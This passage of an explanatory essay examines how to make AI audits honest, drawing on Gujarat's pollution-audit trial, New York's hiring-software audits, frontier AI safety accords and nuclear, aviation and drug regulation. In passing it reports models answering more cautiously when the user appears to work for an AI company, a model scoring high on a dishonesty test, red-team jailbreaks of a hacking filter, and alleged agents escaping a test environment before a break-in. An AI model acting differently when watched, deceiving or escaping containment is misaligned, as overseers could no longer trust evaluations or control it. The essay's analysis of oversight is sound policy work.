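- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the same checkers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine dust from boilers, but the checkers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the checkers' readings. Someone inventing a reading would have reason to choose that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

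Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent, but some remained. Under the new system, 39 percent of dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the checkers' readings at the same plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system, so the result wasn't only due to the trial attracting more honest auditors.

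About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28 percent. This finding is less certain than the one about false readings. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

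The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction. The board's records show that it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70 percent of the time when its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a plant was only slightly over. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

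### Which part of the package worked

The trial doesn't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test each part separately. An overseer who copies only the random assignment, or only the central pool, can't expect the same 80 percent.

Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits helped. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked became more accurate, even at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back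 to the client.

Each part probably depends on the others. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of £10,000 a year from the chatbot's developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. An unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, so honesty costs the auditor an expected 0.4 × £50,000 = £20,000. If the auditor is caught filing a false report, it loses a licence worth £200,000. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of getting caught is above 20,000 ÷ 200,000, or 10 percent.

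If nobody repeats the auditor's work, that chance is close to zero, and the threat to the licence means little. Gujarat's old system had this problem. Random assignment removes most of the £20,000, because the plant can no longer reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract. The plant could still offer a bribe, but repeat visits make a bribe more expensive. None of this helps if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

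### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries. A checker can measure the dust in a chimney with the same instrument that the auditor used. A second team could likewise repeat some parts of an AI audit, such as a score on a fixed set of questions, but could not check in the same way a judgement that a company's safeguards are "adequate". *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

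Sampling also catches habitual cheating more reliably than a single lie. Suppose a checker repeats ten of an audit's 50 results. If 29 percent of the results are false, the checker has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.71^10) of picking at least one false result. If only one is false, the chance is 20 percent. Gujarat's auditors cheated habitually, but an AI auditor who wanted to please a client might soften only the finding that would delay a release. An overseer should therefore repeat the results that the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest.

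The visits in Gujarat also had to be unannounced, because plants had known when their auditor was coming and could turn on the filters that day. AI models may do something similar. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. A checker who wants to know how the chatbot treats customers should probably pose as a customer.

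### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the longest public record of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor compares how often the tool advances people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

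Few employers have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers and found only 13 different reports. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a later search by the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities. After hundreds of hours, the researchers had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automation.

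The other 98 percent may not all have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tool. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer violated the law or was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports in the earlier study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 percent of them were above 0.8, which is a good result. The tools may be that fair, but the published results could also make the tools in use look fairer than they are, because an employer that gets a bad result could decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool and publish nothing.

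Missing data is another reason for doubt. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of another 50 applicants who did not give their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be (52 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5, or 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule in this way. The people who leave the box blank are seldom all of one sex, but many of the reports don't contain enough information to rule out this worst case.

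The rules also leave many decisions to the auditor and client. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The employer can leave out data from particular periods as long as it discloses the choice.

### What happened when someone checked the regulator

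The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's guide. The department received only two complaints in two years. These low numbers are weak evidence that employers complied with the law. In a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office explained that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed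 their use of AI nor posted an audit, and that applicants often didn't know that software was screening them.

Even someone who did know might not have got through, because the Comptroller also found failures in the city's complaint line. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations. DCI Consulting, DLA Piper and the technology vendor all stand to gain when employers worry about enforcement, but they are repeating the Comptroller's findings.

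In New York, the Comptroller found that the regulator had missed problems, and Gerchick and colleagues found weak methods and missing data. But unlike in Gujarat, nobody has repeated the audits on the employers' own data, so we don't know whether New York's auditors falsify their numbers.

### The HireVue audit

An accurate audit can still mislead people. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. HireVue had hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, for the audit.

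Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it didn't support such a broad claim. The auditors had examined only one use of the software, and not the facial analysis that critics had attacked. HireVue said it had already dropped facial analysis from new assessments. That is a fair reason not to audit it, but it doesn't make the announcement more accurate.

Engler objected to the scope of the audit and how HireVue described it. He did not show that the auditors had reported anything false. Gujarat's reforms would not have prevented this, because a randomly assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee can still truthfully answer a question that is too narrow. In Gujarat, the state had already decided which pollutants to measure and set a limit for each. For AI, an overseer who takes over hiring the auditor also has to decide what the audit covers.

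### What six frontier developers have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of the most advanced AI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

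The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal (2026) reported in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* that the accord leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The original text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

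| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans to build, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check progress |

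The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the commitment by signing a contract on December 31, and the auditor could still be working when the company releases its next two models.

The dates are also in an odd order, since each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. This could be useful if the auditor can criticise the draft standards. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later have to judge its own advice, and the companies will have the final say on their content.

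In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out a bigger gap. The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and independent review of their work.

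Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so rules that favour accredited firms would probably bring it business. Her criticism of the accord is still right, and anyone can check it against the text. Her proposed remedy needs more caution, because Gujarat's auditors also had certificates.

### What the state laws add

The Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording.

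The Illinois audit is a compliance review, because the auditor will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The question in such a review is fairly clear, ordinary audit firms have experience with similar work, and a developer that has quietly stopped doing something it promised will find that harder to hide. But the auditor will be comparing each developer with a limit that the developer wrote, whereas Gujarat's auditors compared each plant with a limit set by the state.

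California has concentrated on the auditors. Besides setting up its register, it will have a state agency convene working groups under SB 813 to develop standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license these organisations, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

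The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* adds two more examples. Connecticut will run a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help companies defend themselves in court. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations that report to federal overseers. The institute also describes California's SB 813 as a failed bill that would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits, but Xinhua and the Transparency Coalition report that the state enacted it. The coalition's account of the law mentions no such protection.

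The institute's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the verification organisations under these schemes. If so, the schemes would keep the feature of Gujarat's old system that caused the harm.

### Five ways to arrange an audit

| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What a lenient auditor stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen auditor | The developer | The developer | Its reputation |
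| Licensed verification organisation | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer | Its licence |
| Graded assurance levels | Probably the developer, on standard terms | Not settled | Its accreditation |
| Assignment by a public body | The public body, by lot | The developer, through a fixed fee | Part of its fee, and future work |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's own money |

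Letting developers choose their own auditors is the quickest arrangement, and it can start without a new law. Developers also know which outsiders have the skills. Defenders usually argue that an audit firm depends on its reputation. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out.

That example shows that an auditor can lose everything, but the fear of that did not stop Arthur Andersen from signing. Reputation probably has some effect, though it clearly wasn't enough in Gujarat's old market. Duflo and colleagues cite separate work in which more accurate auditors earned somewhat higher fees even there.

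Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. An auditor of frontier AI developers could face similar pressure, because it has perhaps half a dozen possible clients and losing one could be a disaster.

**Licensed verification organisations.** Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes that governments set the safety outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Competition would push these organisations to improve their methods. Supporters of the idea argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a version of it into model legislation.

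The argument about expertise is good, but the argument about competition depends on what the customer wants to buy. Licensed auditors in Gujarat competed by charging less than an honest audit cost. A certificate that helps a developer in court, as in Connecticut, is worth more to the developer than one that only satisfies a regulator, so the developer has a stronger reason to look for an organisation that will grant one easily.

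Licensing might work much better if the state regularly repeated some of the audits and withdrew licences when it found false results. Gujarat's board already had the power to strike auditors off, but it gave most audit reports only a formal review because it assumed they were inaccurate.

An "audited" company may have had an auditor read a document for a week or work inside the company for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

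Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which gives auditors more access to unpublished information and relies less on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which would help an overseer whose certificate covers an older version of the model.

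The levels would largely solve the problem Desai identified, since two developers could no longer present very different audits as equivalent. But the levels measure how thoroughly an auditor could investigate, and an auditor with excellent access can still be too lenient with a client. Even the fourth level concerns deception by the company, while in Gujarat the auditors themselves reported false numbers.

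Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Their most promising idea is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. If it repeated part of each audit, it would do roughly what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

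Many of the paper's authors have a professional interest in more auditing. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier models, and of the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. According to the paper, its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. Their interest is a reason to look carefully at their estimate of how much auditing the world needs, but it matters less for judging whether the levels make sense.

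**Assignment by a public body.** This is the only one of the five designs supported by a randomised trial. A state could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with ties to the developer, and draw one by lot. The developer would pay a fixed fee to the state, which would pay the auditor. In Gujarat, software has drawn auditors this way across the state since 2015, and plants pay a set fee. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the trial's reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

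Drawing by lot is poorly suited to choosing AI auditors because they are not interchangeable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few groups could field such a team for a frontier developer, so a state might have to draw from three names or assemble a team from several organisations.

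Learning how a frontier company works also takes months, so a yearly draw would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in complicated industries. The disadvantage is that auditors make friends with the staff. Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, but Chiodo worries about auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks on Fridays. A lottery won't do much to prevent these friendships after the first few months.

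Politics may be the biggest obstacle. 3ie, the organisation that supported the trial, attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions. A court was already supervising pollution control, citizens were angry, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system had failed. AI developers have less reason to agree, because nobody has yet shown that their audits are false.

New York's experience also suggests that the public body needs oversight. The department found one problem where the Comptroller found 17, and letting it pick auditors would not by itself make it a good overseer.

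**Mandatory insurance.** The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer may have to pay for the damage if it underestimates a risk, while an auditor who makes the same mistake usually still gets paid. Evidence from Gujarat offers some indirect support, because reports there seem to have become more accurate when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy.

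Insurers have a much weaker reason to prevent disasters that cost more than the policy covers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 billion and the policy pays out at most £500 million. Spending £1 million a year on better checks would cut the yearly risk from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. This would save society £10 million a year on average but the insurer only £500,000, so the insurer would not pay for the checks.

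Insurers also use past claims to set premiums. They could soon have plenty of claims about wrong medical advice from chatbots, but they have none from an AI catastrophe, so a premium for that would be little more than guesswork. Some insurers seem reluctant to offer such coverage. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies. Mandatory insurance therefore looks more promising for the pharmacy's chatbot than for the dangers covered by California's SB 53.

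Here too, some advocates sell what they recommend. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has a certification scheme for AI agents, and it recently launched a joint offering with the American accountants' institute that includes retesting every quarter. Desai calls this promising. Quarterly retests improve on an annual certificate, but a buyer should still find out who chooses the tests and whether anyone else repeats them.

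### What a buyer can arrange without a law

The pharmacy chain could copy much of the Gujarat package in its contract. It would define the audit's scope itself, starting with the obscure drugs, then choose four firms with the right skills and no ties to the developer, and pick one of them at random. Before the work began, the developer would pay a fixed fee into an account the chain controls.

A second firm would repeat the tests that matter most to the conclusion and a random fifth of the others, using ordinary customer accounts. The chain would hold back a quarter of the first firm's fee until it had seen whether the results agreed, allowing for chance differences between runs. It would also promise both firms that an unfavorable report would not affect their chances of future work.

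A small chain probably couldn't get a frontier developer to accept these terms, but the smaller company that builds the chatbot on a frontier developer's model may well accept them, especially if several chains ask for the same contract and share the cost of the second firm.

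## Making the developer act on findings

An auditor can report a flaw, but fixing it is up to the developer. In Gujarat, the industrial plants that cut pollution after honest audits were mostly those with reason to fear the regulator. Few AI developers have had a regulator to fear, so it matters how often they fix the flaws outsiders find without that pressure.

### How often developers respond in public

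Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler tried to measure this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and then narrowed them down:

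- They classed 211 findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks.
- Of those, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

The researchers then looked for each company's response. They counted only specific mitigations in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

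The 86 percent is the share of the 179 findings without a publicly credited fix, not the share of dangerous flaws that developers left unfixed. If developers fixed a share *f* of the findings and publicly credited the finder for a share *c* of those fixes, the study could observe only the product, *f* × *c* = 25/179, or 14 percent. If developers always gave credit, they fixed 14 percent of the findings. If they gave credit half the time, they fixed 28 percent, and if they gave it about one time in seven, they fixed them all.

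There are ordinary reasons why *c* might be low. A company's lawyers may not want it to admit a flaw, and its engineers may not want to tell attackers where to look. Many fixes arrive with the next model, which changes so much at once that nobody attributes any one improvement to an outside report. Developers had also had little time to respond to findings from August 2026. And some responses change a document rather than a model, as when Anthropic revised its risk reports after METR's reviews.

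The study could also overcount fixes, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. So we can't tell from the study how many flaws remain. But it does show that for about six in seven of the significant findings, the public record isn't enough to confirm that the developer responded adequately. That is a serious problem for buyers and legislators, who usually have no other evidence.

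Of the checks researchers could do themselves, rerunning the original tests would come closest to settling the question. If they repeated a random 50 of the 154 tests and found 40 flaws still there, they could estimate that about 80 percent of the flaws had survived, give or take nine percentage points. They would have to exclude models the companies have since retired. Dated records of when each company learned of a flaw, what it changed and who checked the change would be better evidence, but the companies would have to supply them.

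OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows that a developer's public response to a finding can leave much unresolved. Before releasing this programming model in February, OpenAI had red-teamers spend 1,375 hours attacking a filter meant to block help with hacking. They found six "universal jailbreaks", tricks that got past the filter on all six test requests, and 14 that worked on most of them. OpenAI wrote that these were "not blocking and will be remediated", citing the nature of the tricks and its other safeguards, but it gave no date. The UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak in about ten hours that succeeded on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests within 200 tries.

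OpenAI may well have been right that its other safeguards were enough, and it deserves credit for publishing the numbers. But its promise that the problem "will be remediated" has no deadline, so nobody can show that the fix is late.

### Developers that departed from their own commitments

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks how AI companies change or break their own safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out Midas's cases against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. A list of departures from policy can't show how often companies keep their promises, and Midas wants stricter rules. But anyone can check some of the cases against the companies' own documents.

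In the simplest case, xAI released a model, Grok Code Fast 1, that failed the company's own condition for deployment. xAI's risk framework, dated 20 August 2025, required models to score below 50 percent for dishonesty on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie (xAI, 2025). Six days later, the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) reported a score of 71.9 percent. The Information credits another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, with pointing this out.

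xAI's explanation in the card was that it expected people to use the model for programming and not as a general assistant, so the result was no serious concern. The card doesn't mention the 50 percent limit. It does say that people can use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, which undermines the explanation. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own than with one that only chats.

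OpenAI disputes the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as "High" in hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. Midas says this should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it said this model had not shown.

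OpenAI acknowledges in its own system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, which weakens its answer. It had classed the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, yet it treated a lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason to go without the safeguards. The framework may allow this, but a company that interprets its own rules cautiously for one risk and generously for another needs someone else to interpret them.

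Midas made another complaint in September 2026. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to comply with SB 53, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, did not mention the tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that the framework explains how its existing practices match the law, but this does not explain why the system cards left out the tiers.

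Even if a court agreed with Midas, the fine would be at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, about 730,000 times as much.

California can also use other laws. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment. The state has yet to prove this, and even if it does, the court will be acting after the harm has happened.

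### Grade the finding

Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing formal mechanisms from industries where regulators have for decades had to get companies to respond to findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, colour-codes inspection findings by how much the problem raised the yearly chance of reactor core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. The colour largely determines how much extra inspection follows.

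In October 2010, a valve in an emergency cooling system failed to open at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, fixed the valve but disputed how serious the failure was. The NRC graded it red, rejected the operator's appeal, and spent more than two years on additional inspections that went well beyond the valve. If the NRC had graded the failure green, it would probably have closed the case once the valve was fixed.

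Nobody can calculate the risk from an AI flaw as precisely as nuclear risk, and even the nuclear figures depend on models that could be wrong. A rough grade is still useful if someone other than the developer assigns it, but OpenAI itself gave its product the grade "not blocking."

### Set a deadline

In August 2001, the NRC became worried about cracks in the lids of certain reactors and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but settled for a shutdown by 16 February.

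When workers examined the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

Because of the deadline, the reactor shut down about six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy wanted. If the NRC had kept to its original date, it would have shut down about six weeks before that. An overseer will also be asked for extensions, often for plausible engineering reasons. It could agree only if the developer reduces the risk in the meantime, perhaps by switching off the affected feature.

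### Require a written answer

When a company wants to sell shares to the American public, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read its accounts and send written questions. They usually ask for a reply within ten business days, and they later publish the correspondence.

Groupon, which sold discount vouchers online, went through this in 2011. It had emphasised a measure of profit that left out much of its marketing costs. By that measure it made $61 million in 2010, while ordinary accounting showed an operating loss of $420 million. Groupon dropped the measure after the SEC's staff questioned it. The staff also questioned how Groupon counted revenue, and it stopped including the share of each voucher's price that it passed on to merchants. This cut its reported revenue for 2010 from $713 million to $313 million before investors bought any shares in the offering.

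In answering a finding about an AI flaw, the developer should state whether it accepts the finding, what caused the flaw, what will change and by when. If it disagrees, it should give its evidence. These answers would also provide a dated record linking each fix to a finding, which would largely remove the ambiguity in the Belfer Center study.

Written answers can be false, so the overseer still has to check the repair. FirstEnergy's staff had misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and in 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove this and agreed to pay $28 million. But a false written answer is at least easier to punish than a vague assurance in a meeting.

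### Retest the repair

Boeing had estimated that a battery on its 787 airliner would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States, and other countries followed.

Boeing proposed better insulation between the cells of the 787's battery and a steel box to contain any fire. Before Boeing tested these changes, the FAA approved a plan for how the tests would be run and what would count as a pass. FAA engineers also attended the tests. Airlines resumed 787 flights in late April. The following January, a battery cell overheated in a 787 parked in Tokyo, and the new box contained the damage. The FAA was less sceptical of Boeing over the 737 MAX, so a regulator that oversees one retest well may not do so every time.

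To retest an AI system, testers need the version that customers will get and questions that the developer hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. Gallagher gives an example from February 2026, when Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a difficult puzzle test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first said that its safety evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. It later said that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the update was safe to launch.

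### State in advance what blocks release

The American drug law of 1938 followed a disaster with a medicine whose maker had tested its appearance, fragrance and flavour, but not its safety. As the newsletter essay *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* recounts, the law required companies to prove that a drug was safe before they marketed it. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling.

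In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The company could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where some women had received it in trials or from abroad. In 1962, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

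Kelsey could hold up thalidomide without proving it was dangerous, because under the existing rule an incomplete application could not go ahead, and she did not work for the company that would lose money.

AI developers have written blocking rules for themselves, with less success. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The company dropped the promise in February 2026.

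OpenAI's framework calls for certain safeguards before development continues on a model with "Critical" hacking ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted critics who thought the models involved had already met that definition, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether they had.

Blocking a system can also do harm. Critics of the FDA have long argued that patients die waiting for useful drugs, and a delayed AI model might have helped defenders find software flaws before criminals did. An overseer may sometimes have good reason to let a flawed system go ahead, but it should record the reason and who made the decision, so that exceptions don't become routine without anyone noticing.

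### One finding from discovery to decision

Suppose the pharmacy chain plans to launch its chatbot on Monday, 1 March 2027. On 4 January, the chain and the developer sign a contract that sets these grades. The rate is the share of conversations in which the flaw would lead a customer to read a dangerous dose.

| Grade | Estimated rate | Written answer due | Retest due | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
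| Low | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 working days | With the next version | Goes ahead |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10 working days | Within 60 days | Goes ahead |
| High | Above 1 in 100,000, or nobody can estimate it | 5 working days | Before launch | Waits |

On 18 January, the red team asks the chatbot 40 questions about liquid medicines, giving the amounts in spoonfuls. Twelve of the answers contain a dangerous dose. The filter misses them because its table covers only tablets. In the chain's trial, three of 6,000 customers, or one in 2,000, had asked a question like this. The estimated rate of dangerous answers is therefore 12/40 × 1/2,000, or 15 in 100,000. The next day, the chain grades the finding High and sends it to the developer, which has until 26 January to answer.

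The developer answers on time. It accepts that the chatbot is wrong, but says that in its experience only one customer in 10,000 asks about spoonfuls. Three questions in a trial are too few to test that figure. Even if the figure is right, the rate would be 3 in 100,000 and the grade would stay the same, so nobody needs to settle the disagreement. The developer promises to add liquid medicines to the filter's table by 12 February.

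The chain allows this one flaw at most half of its overall limit of one dangerous dose in 100,000 conversations. If one customer in 2,000 asks such a question, at most 1 percent of the answers can be dangerous. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, the red team has to ask 300 new questions and find no dangerous answers, but on 15 February it finds two.

The developer objects, correctly, that two failures in 300 is 0.67 percent, which is below the limit. But with so few failures, the real rate could be around 2 percent. The chain, which had asked for zero failures, refuses to launch this version.

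The developer then offers a version that sends every question about liquid medicines to a human pharmacist. The red team tries another 300 questions on 22 February and can't get it to give a dose. The chain launches on 1 March for tablets and capsules only, and changes the context in the safety case to match.

The developer eventually discovers that the chatbot sometimes reads "tsp" as a tablespoon, and fixes the error. On 15 March, the red team asks 300 new questions and finds no dangerous answers. A week later, the chain turns on the chatbot's answers about liquid medicines. It publishes the original finding, the red team's name, the developer's answer and the result of every retest, including the one that failed.

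The failed retest belongs in the record because a developer with unlimited attempts would probably pass eventually. If exactly 1 percent of the answers were still dangerous, the chatbot would have about a 5 percent chance of giving no dangerous answers to 300 questions. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be about 40 percent. The contract therefore requires the developer to explain what it has changed before the red team will test again.
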